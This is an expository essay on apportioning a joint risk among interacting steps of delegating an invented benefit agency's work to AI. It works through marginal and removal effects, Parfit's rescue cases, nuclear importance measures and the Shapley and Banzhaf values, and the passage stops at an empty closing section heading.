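# Dividing a joint risk among interacting steps: marginal, average and Shapley shares

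## Why the parts of a joint risk need not add up

When several causes together produce a risk, people often want to know how much of it each cause accounts for. Doctors and courts face this question in cases of disease. Cox (1984) began *Probability of Causation and the Attributable Proportion Risk* with a uranium miner who smokes and develops lung cancer, and asked how likely it is that radiation, rather than tobacco, was the cause. In the simplest case, each cause adds a fixed amount of risk regardless of the others, and the amounts sum to the total. But if the effect of one cause depends on which others are present, the amounts may sum to more or less than the total, and "the contribution" of a single cause no longer has an obvious meaning. Decisions to hand work to artificial intelligence (AI) can interact in this way. For example, handing over a task may do little harm while people still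 check the results, but a great deal once they stop checking.

### An invented agency

The following example and its numbers are invented. A public agency decides applications for a benefit. At the start, officials write, approve and carry out each decision. The agency also keeps trained staff who could resume the work if part of it were handed to a machine. The agency then takes three delegation steps, each of which is a handover of a task or decision power from people to an AI system.

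- Step A: the agency lets AI draft the decisions.
- Step B: it lets AI carry decisions out without an official's sign-off.
- Step C: it dissolves the trained staff who could take the work back.

Step C transfers no new task, but it belongs on the list because the agency gives up its power to resume the tasks it has already transferred. The harm is that the agency can no longer correct its decisions, and the risk is the chance, in percentage points, that this happens within ten years.

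| Steps taken | Added risk, v |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 1 |
| B | 2 |
| C | 0 |
| A and B | 5 |
| A and C | 1 |
| B and C | 6 |
| A, B and C | 12 |

Dissolving the reserve staff adds no risk while officials still do all the work, because there is no work for the staff to take back. It also adds none after step A alone, because officials who sign every decision still know how to make one. Once AI carries out decisions without sign-off, dissolving the staff raises the risk from 2 points to 6, or from 5 points to 12 if AI also drafts the decisions.

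The table gives a risk function v. For any set of steps S, v(S) is the risk above the baseline when the agency has taken exactly the steps in S. The baseline is the agency before any handover. An agency run entirely by people might also lose the ability to correct its decisions, for example through corruption or a lost archive, but v excludes that risk, so v of the empty set is zero. The baseline and the list of steps are choices, and different choices would give different numbers.

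A step's marginal contribution to a set of other steps is the change in risk when the agency adds the step to that set. For step i and a set S that does not contain it, this is v(S with i) − v(S). With three steps, each has four marginal contributions, one for every combination of the other two.

| Step | No other step taken | One other step taken | Both others taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 (after B), 1 (after C) | 6 |
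| B | 2 | 4 (after A), 6 (after C) | 11 |
| C | 0 | 0 (after A), 4 (after B) | 7 |

Two of these have their own names. The stand-alone effect, in the first column of figures, is the risk a step adds when the agency has taken no other steps. The removal effect, in the last column, is the step's marginal contribution when all the others are in place, which is also how much the risk would fall if the agency undid that step alone.

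The stand-alone effects are 1, 2 and 0, which sum to 3. The removal effects are 6, 11 and 7, which sum to 24. The total for all three steps together is 12. Each figure correctly gives the effect of taking or undoing one step, but it is a mistake to add these effects together. Undoing B would save 11 points and undoing C would save 7, but undoing both would save only 11, because step A alone would still leave the agency with 1 point.

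The stand-alone figures err in the other direction, by understating the risk. A reviewer who examined each step as if it were the only one would put the combined risk at a quarter of its real size and would pass step C as risk-free. According to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a related problem arises with AI systems that only give advice, because a check at launch that no single answer can do much harm misses that users stop second-guessing the system as the exchange goes on.

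### Where the missing points are

The gap between 3, 12 and 24 has an exact explanation. It requires splitting the risk function into interaction terms. An interaction term is the part of the risk that appears only when all members of a given set of steps are present. Game theorists call it a Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi. To find it, one takes the risk of the set and subtracts the interaction terms of every smaller set inside it, starting with single steps and working upwards:

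- A alone: 1
- B alone: 2
- C alone: 0
- A and B: 5 − 1 − 2 = 2
- A and C: 1 − 1 − 0 = 0
- B and C: 6 − 2 − 0 = 4
- A, B and C: 12 − (1 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 0 + 4) = 3

For a single step, the term is the stand-alone effect. The nonzero terms are 1, 2, 2, 4 and 3. They must sum to 12 because the last subtraction assigns whatever the terms for the smaller sets leave over.

Now suppose the agency undoes step B. Every term that needs B disappears: the 2 points of B alone, the 2 it shares with A, the 4 it shares with C and the 3 that need all three steps. The removal effect of B is therefore 11 points. The 4 points that need both B and C would also disappear if the agency undid C, so they also count in the removal effect of C. Adding up the removal effects therefore counts each term once for every step it needs, which gives 1 + 2 + (2 × 2) + (2 × 4) + (3 × 3) = 24. The stand-alone effects omit every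 term that needs more than one step.

Nine of the 12 points, then, come from combinations of steps and belong to no single step. Much of the disagreement about shares is about these nine points. Anyone who wants the shares to sum to the total, a requirement known as adding-up, needs a rule for assigning the nine points. The best-known rule, the Shapley share, averages a step's marginal contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. Other rules use the order in which events happened, or divide the total equally among the steps. One can also hold that the nine points have no correct division.

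### Complements and substitutes

The agency's steps are complements, meaning that one makes another more dangerous. If no interaction term is negative and at least one is positive, the removal effects sum to more than the total and the stand-alone effects sum to less. The extreme case is a harm that needs every step. If the 12 points arose only with A, B and C all in place, each removal effect would be 12 and their sum would be 36. A model that multiplies risk factors together is all-or-nothing in this way, since a single zero makes the product zero. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, caution that such a restriction needs a justification specific to the pathway. It would not be justified for the agency, because A and B together carry 5 points of risk even if the trained staff stay.

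Steps can also be substitutes, where one does damage that another would have done anyway. A second invented agency gives two tasks, D and E, to the same AI model. There is a 10% chance that the model has a hidden fault, and either handover is enough for that fault to leave the agency unable to correct its decisions. Making both handovers adds no new way to fail, so v(D) = v(E) = v(D and E) = 10. Undoing either handover alone leaves the risk at 10 points, so both removal effects are zero, even though the handovers added 10 points of risk. The stand-alone effects sum to 20, and the interaction term of the pair is 10 − 10 − 10 = −10.

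Philosophers and lawyers call a harm like this overdetermined, meaning that it would have happened even if any one of its causes had been absent. The manager who approved D can truthfully say that the decision made no difference, given E, and the manager who approved E can say the same, given D. But the two decisions together caused the harm. A shared fault is a plausible assumption. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the market through which businesses connect their software to large language models. They warn that the scattered mistakes of many human decision-makers may be replaced by the shared mistakes of a few systems.

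Even independent risks don't add up exactly. Two independent risks of 10% combine to 19%, because the chance of escaping both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Adding them gives 20%, which double-counts the 1% chance that both happen. Removing either risk lowers the combined risk by 9 percentage points, so the two removal effects sum to 18 points. With ten such risks, the combined chance is about 65%, whereas addition gives 100%.

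This last kind of non-additivity comes from the scale. Independent risks add exactly if each is measured by the logarithm of the chance of escaping it. Changing the scale therefore removes some apparent interactions and may create others. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about their illustrative model, which passes a sum of factors and their interactions through an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. They note that a positive interaction inside the sum does not guarantee a positive interaction in the final score. In the first agency's case, the total would have been 2.98 points if the three steps had been independent, with the same stand-alone effects. The other nine or so points reflect a real dependence of one step on another, not the choice of scale.

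### Why the question arises for AI

Interest in the combined effect of many handovers owes a good deal to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argued that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden seizure of power by machines. As AI replaces human labour and thought, deliberate controls such as voting and consumer choice weaken, and so does the less visible protection people have had because firms and governments needed them to function. In this account, no single handover is decisive. More recently, Chin and colleagues described humanity's loss of control as, in many cases, a compounding accumulation of local delegations that are often rational for those who make them. They see the same pattern inside organisations, where stated goals can drift away from actual values even though no single decision was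 clearly wrong. If that picture is right, reviewers who assess each handover by itself could approve every one and still miss most of the danger.

Whether it is right depends largely on the signs of the interaction terms. Jedlička (2026) raises a serious objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, which is that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that reinforces the risk. They leave out resistance, open conflict and organised opposition, which have redirected technologies before. At the agency, dissolving the trained staff might provoke a strike, or a law that brings the sign-off back. Step C would then lower the risk that step B creates, and the interaction term for B and C would be negative.

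The evidence so far is thin and mixed. In trials that Chin and colleagues report, people who had worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant solved 57% of the test problems after the assistant was withdrawn without warning, compared with 73% for people who never had one. That favours the reinforcing view, since handing over the work seems to weaken people's ability to take it back. The payments company Klarna is an example of correction. It replaced much of its customer-service workforce with an AI system, found that service got worse on unusual cases, and committed to rehiring. But Klarna could see the decline and find people to hire. An agency whose work depends on rare training, and whose errors are hard to notice, might be able to do neither.

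### Blame and decision

People ask for a share of a joint risk for two purposes. One is to assign blame or liability after the harm has occurred. For cases of this kind, such as the miner's, Cox proposed generalising the "probability of causation" to calculate each factor's share of a jointly caused risk. In its usual form, that probability is the extra risk due to one exposure divided by the whole risk. Applied to the first agency's removal effects, the usual formula assigns A 50% of the added risk, B 92% and C 58%. These shares sum to 200%, so a court that used them to divide compensation would award twice the damages.

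The other purpose is to decide what to do next. An agency deciding whether to rebuild its trained staff has no damages to divide, so the figures for different steps need not sum to the total. It needs to know what would change if it acted, given the steps already in place and those it expects to take. For the second agency, a removal effect of zero is the right answer, because undoing E alone would not make it safer. If the same zero were used to assign blame, it would clear both managers and leave nobody responsible for the 10 points.

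## The case for marginal contributions

For the second agency, a removal effect of zero was the right guide to action, even though it was useless for assigning blame. People who hold the marginal view reason this way about every choice. They judge an act by the difference it makes given everything else, including what other people do. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, stated this as a principle about benefit and harm. He held that an act harms people if they would have suffered less harm had the agent acted otherwise, even if other people's acts were also among the causes.

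For the first agency's three steps, the principle gives removal effects of 6, 11 and 7 points. Each figure is the effect of undoing one step while keeping the other two. The agency can take only one of these options, so there is no reason for the figures to sum to 12.

### Parfit's rescue missions

Parfit defended the principle by attacking a rival he called the share-of-the-total view, on which each person who helps to produce a benefit produces a share of it. In his First Rescue Mission, floodwater threatens a hundred trapped miners. Four people standing on a platform would be heavy enough to raise a lift and save them all. Five people are willing to go, but one of them could instead save ten other people elsewhere, single-handedly. If all five go to the platform, each one's share is 100/5 = 20 lives, which is more than ten. A rescuer who counts by shares therefore joins the other four,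 and the ten people die even though four rescuers were enough to save the miners.

In the Second Rescue Mission, counting by shares gives the wrong answer in the other direction. The task again needs four people, but only four can come, and one of them could save fifty people elsewhere. Each rescuer's share of the hundred lives is 25, so a rescuer who counts by shares leaves to save the fifty, and the hundred die. Rescuers should instead compare the total lives saved, which are 110 against 100 in the first case and 100 against 50 in the second. Chappell (2021) comments in *Parfit's Ethics* that dividing any of these numbers by the size of the group adds no moral insight.

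Parfit also tried to repair the share view by counting how each person's joining changes the others' shares. In the first mission, a fifth rescuer who joins cuts the shares of the other four from 25 lives to 20. Subtracting those losses from the newcomer's own share leaves 20 − (4 × 5) = 0. In the second mission, a rescuer who joins raises the shares of the other three from nothing to 25, and adding those gains gives 25 + (3 × 25) = 100. Both results now point to the right choice, but they are no longer shares, because each of the four people in the second mission counts as saving a hundred lives, which makes 400 lives for a hundred people saved. Parfit saw no problem with this, since each of them does save a hundred people, with the help of the others. Some philosophers go further and deny that responsibility is a fixed sum.

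The same correction works for any rule whose shares sum to the total. The sum of all shares with a step in place, minus the sum without it, equals the total with the step minus the total without it, which is the step's marginal contribution. Suppose the first agency divides its 12 points equally, 4 to each step. If it undid C, A and B would divide 5 points, or 2.5 each. C's presence therefore raises each of their shares by 1.5 points, and C's corrected figure is 4 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 7, which equals its removal effect, 12 − 5.

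Eggleston (2003), in *Does Participation Matter?*, notes that Parfit's attack on shares echoes earlier work by Donald Regan (1980), which contrasted "marginal" with "contributory" consequences. Suppose eighty people take part in a project that any sixty of them could complete. Each gets credit for an eightieth of the benefit on the contributory approach, but for none of it on the marginal approach, since the other seventy-nine would have been enough. The contributory approach is attractive because it seems odd to say that nobody produced a benefit that did come about. But Sachs (2004), discussing Regan, doubts that one can say what an act "contributed" to a result if it was neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

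### The Shapley share in the same cases

The Shapley share gives such a contribution an exact meaning. But in the rescue cases it leads to the same mistakes as simple division by head count, even though it is built from marginal contributions.

Suppose the five willing rescuers arrive at the platform one at a time. Three people cannot raise the lift and a fifth adds nothing, so only the fourth to arrive makes a difference. Each rescuer comes fourth in one-fifth of the possible orders, which gives a Shapley share of 100 × 1/5 = 20 lives. Since that is more than the ten lives to be saved elsewhere, comparing the two numbers favours staying, even though leaving saves more people. The comparison also favours the wrong choice when there are four rescuers and all are indispensable. Each then comes last, and so completes the group, in a quarter of the orders. The resulting share of 25 lives is less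 than the fifty to be saved elsewhere, which favours leaving, even though staying saves more people.

A defender could object that this calculation leaves out the people elsewhere. Suppose any of the five could make the trip to save the ten, and let the value of a group be the largest number of lives it could save. Five rescuers can save 110, and by symmetry each has a Shapley share of 22. The plan behind these figures is right, but we find it by comparing totals, before dividing them into shares, and no rescuer can tell from a share of 22 whether to go or stay.

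These arguments are about choosing what to do. The Shapley share might still be a fair way to divide a reward once the miners are safe. Its advocates also have their own examples, in which donors who reason marginally each take full credit for the same result.

### Importance measures in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have long used figures that do not sum to the total risk. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they model how failures of pumps, valves and other parts could combine to cause an accident, and estimate its likelihood. They then rank the parts by "importance measures". Reactors have many backup systems, so few parts can cause an accident alone, and each part's importance depends on the state of the others.

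A part's Birnbaum importance is the risk when that part has certainly failed minus the risk when it certainly works, with every other part at its usual chance of failure. It is a marginal contribution averaged over the possible states of the other parts. If we treat the agency's steps as failures and take the other two steps as certain, each step's Birnbaum importance is its removal effect.

Risk achievement worth is the risk if a part has failed, divided by the present risk. An agency that has taken steps A and B has 5 points of added risk, and step C would raise this to 12, so the risk achievement worth of C is 12/5 = 2.4. Risk reduction worth, the matching ratio for improvements, is the present risk divided by the risk if the part never failed. In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Vesely, Davis and colleagues recommended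 risk reduction worth for finding the improvements that would reduce risk most, and risk achievement worth for finding the parts whose reliability matters most to keeping risk at its present level.

*Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches* (Bäckström, Krcal and Wang, 2024) defines Fussell-Vesely importance as the probability of the accident-causing combinations of failures that include a given part, divided by the probability of all such combinations. At the agency, the interaction terms can stand in for these combinations. The terms that include step B add up to 11 of the 12 points, or 92%, while those that include A add up to 6 and those that include C to 7.

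| Step | Birnbaum importance | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk achievement worth, just before the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 points | 50% | 2 |
| B | 11 points | 92% | 12 |
| C | 7 points | 58% | 2.4 |

In every row the other two steps are in place. The percentages are the same as those from the usual formula for the probability of causation, and they sum to 200%. Engineers accept a total above 100% because, unlike a court awarding damages, they are not dividing anything. If an accident needs two failures, preventing either one prevents the accident, so it counts in full towards the importance of both parts. Scaling the agency's percentages down to sum to 100% would put step B at 46%. Someone who read that as a forecast would expect the return of official sign-off to save 5.5 points, when it would save 11.

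Bäckström and colleagues discuss a system that fails when any two of its three parts fail. Suppose that each part fails independently with a probability of 10%. The system then fails with a probability of 2.8%, and the Fussell-Vesely importance of each part is 68%. But making one part perfect would remove only 64% of the risk. The figures differ because making one part perfect would not help in the case where all three parts fail, since the other two failures are enough. For setting priorities, Bäckström and colleagues recommend the second figure, which is the removal effect divided by the total risk. They call it fractional contribution and prefer it because it measures what would change. The two measures agree for the agency's interaction terms because those terms add up.

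In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that analysts usually calculate importance for single items, although some decisions affect whole groups. A group can matter even if none of its members matters individually. The committee was also uneasy about cut-offs. Some plants rated an item as highly significant if, for example, its Fussell-Vesely importance was above 0.005 and its risk achievement worth was above 2, but nobody knew how these limits related to overall risk. The committee thought that decisions are best made by estimating how each option would change a measure of total risk, such as the frequency of damage to the reactor core, which applies the marginal view to whole options instead of single parts. Importance measures would be a substitute where that is too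 difficult.

### When no single step makes a difference

The committee's warning about groups is close to the main philosophical objection. At the second agency, where tasks D and E went to the same possibly faulty model, both removal effects are zero, so neither task seems to account for any of the 10 points of risk. In a starker example from Parfit, X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Given what the other does, neither makes a difference, so by Parfit's own principle neither harms the victim. It seems to follow, absurdly, that neither acts wrongly.

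Parfit kept the principle but denied that this follows. He argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. On his account, the people who together cause a harm are the members of the smallest group that could have prevented it by all behaving otherwise. The group must be the smallest one to exclude bystanders such as Fred Astaire, since the victim would also have lived if X, Y and Astaire had all acted differently.

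The risk function also makes it easy to calculate the marginal contribution of a set of steps. Undoing both D and E lowers the risk by 10 points, while undoing either one alone doesn't change it. A reviewer with authority over both handovers needs all three figures. Deciding which sets to examine is harder when there are many steps.

Parfit's test for membership works better for a death, which either happens or does not, than for a risk. At the first agency, the smallest set whose reversal would remove all 12 points is A and B, because step C, dissolving the staff, adds no risk on its own. The test therefore leaves out C, although undoing it would save 7 points. For this reason, the effects of sets can supplement the effects of single steps but cannot replace them. Parfit also found a case with no single smallest group. In the Third Rescue Mission, five people stand on the platform where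 four would do. The miners would have died if any two of the five had stayed away, so ten pairs pass the test.

Petersson (2004) argued in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that, by the standard Parfit applies to single acts, the set of acts does not harm anyone either. The effect of the two shots together is measured against what would have happened without that set. The closest alternative is that only one of the two people shoots, which already makes the set incomplete, and the victim still dies. In the same way, "without D and E" could mean that neither handover happens, which lowers the risk by 10 points, or that at least one of them does not happen, which may not lower it at all.

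Petersson suggested that each shot could be wrong because of its own causal tendency, meaning that it starts a process that would lead to the death if nothing else caused it first. He offered this as an account of what people who condemn such acts must believe, without claiming that it was the correct moral theory. Similarly, each of the two handovers has a stand-alone effect of 10 points, which the other handover hides. The ambiguity Petersson found is fairly harmless for someone deciding what to do, though, because cancelling one handover and cancelling both are different options, and they can look up the risk of each.

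Eggleston objected that Parfit gave conflicting answers about whether taking part matters. In the First Rescue Mission, taking part in a rescue that would succeed anyway counts for nothing, but in the shooting, taking part in a killing that would succeed anyway is enough to make an act wrong. A surplus rescuer could use the reasoning from the shooting to justify staying on the platform, since she too would belong to a group that together saves a hundred people.

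Parfit later gave up the appeal to sets. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), he wrote that the mistake was his own and that the effects of single acts are enough. The draft separates what would be right if the agent knew all the facts from what is right given what the agent has reason to believe, and it bases blame on the second. If neither gunman knows about the other, each has reason to believe that he is killing someone, and each is as blameworthy as a successful murderer. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each made the other more likely to do so. Even without an agreement, each ought to hold fire if there is the slightest chance that the other will, because holding fire cannot make things worse and saves the victim if both do it.

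Most decisions about handovers involve this kind of uncertainty. If the manager considering D thinks it 90% likely that E will go ahead, approving D has a 10% chance of adding 10 points of risk, an expected increase of 1 point. This is small, but the manager can no longer say that the decision makes no difference. Refusing may also mean losing benefits, such as the savings AI would have brought. If both managers expect each other to approve, each may do best by approving too, although both would prefer that neither had. Parfit treated such cases as coordination problems, in which people do as well as they can individually but worse than they could together. Anyone who looks only at single marginal contributions, and not at the joint alternative, will miss this problem. The withdrawal of sets in 1988 therefore seems to go too far for an agency, which can often make both decisions at once.

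### Lumpy effects and missing information

A marginal contribution can guide a decision only if the person deciding can find out what it is. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that people often can't. They criticise how effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with each donation, choose among charities that fight global poverty. Evaluators estimate what the next donation will achieve from what past donations achieved, which Côté and Steuwer call "myopic marginalism". This works for bed nets, because one more net does about as much good as the last, but it fails when benefits are lumpy, arriving all at once after an effort passes some threshold.

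In one example, a farmer wants to move a lump of hardened magma that is too heavy for one person. The first worker she hires achieves nothing, but adding a second gets the lump moved. If she judged future workers by the first one's result, she would never hire a second. Social change can follow the same pattern. Footbinding lasted about a thousand years in China, then disappeared within a generation once a large enough minority had abandoned it. A charity that persuades the first few families to abandon such a custom may even leave them worse off. Nearly all the benefit comes from persuading the family that makes the minority large enough.

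The first agency's step C is lumpy in the same sense. It adds nothing until the agency has dropped the sign-off, and then it adds 4 or 7 points. If another agency saw reserve staff dissolved without harm while officials still signed every decision, it might wrongly conclude that such staff are unnecessary.

But the error here comes from applying a figure from one situation to another. Zero was the correct marginal contribution for the agency with sign-off, and 7 is correct for an agency that has AI drafts and no sign-off. The farmer's problem also disappears once she compares hiring nobody with hiring two people. Côté and Steuwer refute an estimate that assumes marginal effects stay constant, but the marginal view does not need that assumption.

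The Shapley share does not solve the problem of missing information either. Côté and Steuwer regard it as the right tool for lumpy benefits in principle, but they point out that it requires knowing what every hypothetical group would achieve. For a social norm, nobody knows in advance how many people must defect before it collapses. At the first agency, calculating one removal effect requires two entries from the table, while calculating one Shapley share requires all eight. With twenty steps, a removal effect still requires two entries, but a Shapley share requires more than a million, unless the risk has a simple structure that allows a shortcut.

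When the other steps are uncertain, one can use expected effects. Suppose an agency has taken step A, is considering step C (dissolving the staff), and sees a 30% chance that later managers will take step B whatever it decides now. Step C adds nothing if B never happens and 7 points if it does, so the expected increase is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 points. Parfit defended counting small chances this way. He argued that if each of many reactor components had a one-in-a-million chance per day of causing a catastrophe, designers would clearly be wrong to ignore those chances, because with enough reactors a catastrophe would happen fairly soon.

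This reply depends on having a probability to multiply by. Côté and Steuwer think that past cases are too few, and too different from one another, to yield a reliable probability for a custom that nobody has yet overturned. They conclude that evaluators should admit that their rankings are less precise than they look. They also point out that a method that detects steady effects and misses those that come all at once will favour options with steady effects, whatever their merits. Better arithmetic would not remove this bias. An agency could easily have it, because it can count the hours that AI drafting saves every week but may not learn what its trained staff were worth until it needs them back.

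## The case for Shapley shares

The first agency's steps add 12 points of risk together, but their removal effects sum to 24 and their stand-alone effects sum to 3, so neither set of figures can divide the total. Adding the steps one at a time gives figures that sum to 12, but each step's figure depends on the order. If the agency takes A, then B, then C, the risk rises by 1 point, then 4, then 7. If it takes C, then B, then A, the risk rises by 0, then 6, then 6. Step C therefore accounts for 7 of the 12 points in the first order and none in the second.

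In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging over all the orders. He was writing about how to divide what players earn together. Here, steps replace players and risk replaces earnings.

| Order | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 6 | 6 | 0 |
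| Sum | 18 | 36 | 18 |
| Shapley share (sum ÷ 6) | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The figures for each order sum to 12, because the increases take the added risk from zero to its full amount. The averages therefore also sum to 12.

With n steps there are n! orders, but many of them repeat the same comparison. If S is the set of steps that come before step i, those steps can come in |S|! different orders, where |S| is their number, and the steps after i can come in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. The Shapley share of step i is therefore

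φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. With three steps, the weight is 1/3 when no other step is in place, 1/6 for each case with one other step, and 1/3 when both others are in place. For step C this gives (1/3 × 0) + (1/6 × 0) + (1/6 × 4) + (1/3 × 7) = 3.

### An equal split of every interaction

A simpler rule gives the same shares: divide each interaction term equally among the steps it needs.

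| Interaction term | Size | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 1 | | |
| B alone | 2 | | 2 | |
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 1 | |
| B and C | 4 | | 2 | 2 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

The 4 points that need both B and C show why the two rules agree. In any order, these points appear when the later of the two steps arrives. B is later in half of the orders and C in the other half, so each averages 2 points. In a term with three members, each member arrives last in a third of the orders, so it averages a third of the term.

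The rule also works for negative terms. At the second agency, tasks D and E have terms of 10 points each and the pair has a term of −10. Each handover therefore gets 10 − 5 = 5 points, although both removal effects are zero.

### Why four axioms leave only one rule

An average over orders is one way among many to reach figures that sum to 12. The main argument for it is a proof that no other rule meets four conditions, which game theorists call axioms:

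- Adding-up: the shares sum to the total risk.
- Symmetry: if two steps make the same marginal contribution to every set of the other steps, they get the same share.
- Null player: a step that never changes the risk, whatever else is in place, gets a share of zero.
- Additivity: if one risk function is the sum of two others, a step's share of it is the sum of its shares of those two.

Shapley himself listed three conditions. As stated in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, his adding-up condition also covers null players.

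The university lecture notes *The Shapley value* give the short proof in full. It starts with a risk function that consists of a single interaction term, such as the 4 points that need both B and C. Step A never changes this risk, so its share is zero by the null-player axiom. B and C are interchangeable, so their shares are equal by symmetry. The shares sum to 4 by adding-up, so B and C must get 2 points each. The same reasoning fixes the shares for any single term. Every risk function can be written as a sum of interaction terms in exactly one way. Additivity then requires each step's share of the whole to be the sum of its shares of the terms, which gives 3, 6 and 3 for the agency. The average over orders meets all four conditions, so the rule also exists.

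The proof needs every axiom. Anyone who gives one up can satisfy the other three with a different rule.

| Axiom given up | A rule that meets the other three | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding-up | Banzhaf value (explained below) | 2.75 | 5.75 | 2.75 |
| Symmetry | Marginal contributions in the fixed order A, B, C | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Null player | Equal share | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Additivity | Removal effects, scaled to sum to 12 | 3 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

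The case for Shapley shares is therefore only as strong as the case for their axioms, and some of those axioms are easier to defend than others when applied to risk. The null-player condition is the hardest to reject, because if a step makes no difference to the risk in any combination, it is unclear what a positive share of that risk could mean. The adding-up condition, that the shares sum to the total, is needed to divide a fixed amount, such as damages, but not to decide what to do next.

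Additivity is attractive when two risks add. Suppose some of the agency's risk comes from technical failure and the rest from officials forgetting the rules, and the agency never counts the same loss under both headings. It can then work out shares for each kind of risk separately and add them up. The axiom also helps when two experts fill in the table of risks differently, because averaging their tables before computing shares gives the same answer as averaging the shares computed from each table. But *The Shapley value* describes additivity as harder to motivate than symmetry, because additivity assumes that the two functions being added do not interact. The chances of independent failures don't add exactly, as the first agency's reviewers would find if they treated the two kinds of failure as independent. Independent risks do add when measured by the logarithm of the chance of escaping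 harm. On that scale, the agency's shares would be 25.2%, 49.4% and 25.4% of the total, equivalent to 3.02, 5.93 and 3.05 points. The difference is small here only because the risks are small.

Additivity also does more work in the proof than it seems to. Applied to any one of the agency's interaction terms alone, the scaling rule in the last row of the table splits it equally, exactly as the Shapley rule does. Applied to all of them together, it moves half a point from B to C. So one can accept the equal split in every simple case and still reject 3, 6 and 3 for the agency. (The scaling rule has a defect of its own, which is that it gives no answer for the second agency, where both removal effects are zero.)

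Symmetry is less plainly fair than it looks. No two of the agency's three steps are interchangeable, so the axiom applies only after additivity has split the risk function into separate terms. The 4 points that require both B and C are then divided equally, although B is dangerous by itself and C is not. One manager could argue that all 4 belong to B, because dissolving the staff was harmless while officials still signed every decision. Another could argue that they belong to C, because the agency was at 2 points until it dissolved the staff. Both managers accept every figure in the table of risks, so further measurement of v would not settle their dispute, and the Shapley rule's equal split is a stipulation.

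An agency could weight the steps unequally without giving up the other axioms. Suppose it thinks dissolving the staff (C) deserves three times the weight of any other step because it is the hardest to reverse. It would split the 4 points into 1 for B and 3 for C, and the three-way term into 0.6, 0.6 and 1.8. The shares would then be 2.6, 4.6 and 4.8, with C's the largest. They would still sum to 12, and the rule would still be additive. Equal weights are a reasonable default when nobody has a reason to treat the steps differently, but an agency may well have such a reason.

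### Doing without additivity

Additivity is open to doubt, so a proof that avoids it would strengthen the case. Young (1982) gave one in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*. He kept adding-up and symmetry but replaced the other two axioms with one condition, strong monotonicity, which requires that a step's share not fall if its marginal contribution to every set of other steps rises or stays the same.

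It follows that a step's share depends only on its own marginal contributions, because if none of them changes, the share can neither fall nor rise. This is enough to derive the agency's shares without additivity. For example, the 2 points from B alone and the 4 points from B and C together don't affect what A adds in any situation, so we can delete them without changing A's share. The remaining terms are 1, 2 and 3 points, 6 in total.

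In this reduced function, C takes part only in the three-way term, so its share must be the same as if that term were the only one. By symmetry and adding-up, A, B and C would then split the term's 3 points equally, so C gets 1 point. B takes part only in the terms of 2 and 3 points, so its share must be the same as if only those terms existed. C would still get 1 of their 5 points, and A and B, which would then be interchangeable, would get 2 each. B therefore gets 2 points, and A gets the remaining 3 of the 6. Young's general proof also works through the terms in stages, using simpler games to fix the shares in more complicated ones.

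Young's condition is easy to defend when different managers answer for different steps. Suppose better drafting software removes the 1 point of risk that step A carries by itself, and the total falls to 11. Step C still adds the same risk as before in every situation, and its Shapley share stays at 3. But its equal share would fall from 4 points to 3.67, and its scaled removal effect from 3.5 to 3.35, so the managers of C would look better because of someone else's improvement. The published version of Young's proof, *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (1985), recommends the Shapley value for dividing costs when, as here, the underlying figures keep changing.

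The lecture notes describe another argument for Shapley shares, due to the economist Roger Myerson. It assumes adding-up and one condition on each pair of steps, that undoing the first must change the second's share by as much as undoing the second changes the first's. If the agency rebuilt its trained staff, B's Shapley share would fall from 6 points to 3. If it brought back official sign-off, C's share would fall from 3 points to 0. Each share is therefore 3 points larger because the other step is present. This is perhaps the best defence of the equal split, because it describes a relation between B and C in the actual agency, where they are not interchangeable. It won't persuade someone who thinks that one of the two deserves more of the blame for what they do together.

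Rival rules, such as the Banzhaf value, have uniqueness proofs too. The lawyer John Banzhaf introduced it in 1965 to measure voting power. It averages a step's contribution over every set of the other steps, with equal weight, as if each other step had a 50% chance of being in place. For step C, the average is (0 + 0 + 4 + 7)/4 = 2.75. The three values sum to 11.25, and the missing 0.75 comes from the three-way term. Each step completes that term only when both of the others are in place, which happens in a quarter of the sets, so each gets a quarter of its 3 points and together they get 2.25. The shortfall can be much larger. If a harm occurred only when all ten of its steps were in place, each step would get 1/512 of it, and the ten together would get about 2%.

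In *On an Axiomatization of the Banzhaf Value without the Additivity Axiom*, Nowak proved that the Banzhaf value is also the only rule that meets a short list of conditions. The list includes Young's requirement that a share depend only on marginal contributions, but it replaces the requirement that shares add up to the total with a condition on merging players. The Banzhaf value is the correct expected increase from a step when the other steps are equally likely to happen or not. It is a poor rule for dividing a joint risk because it would leave part of the total unassigned.

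### Smoking, asbestos and lung cancer

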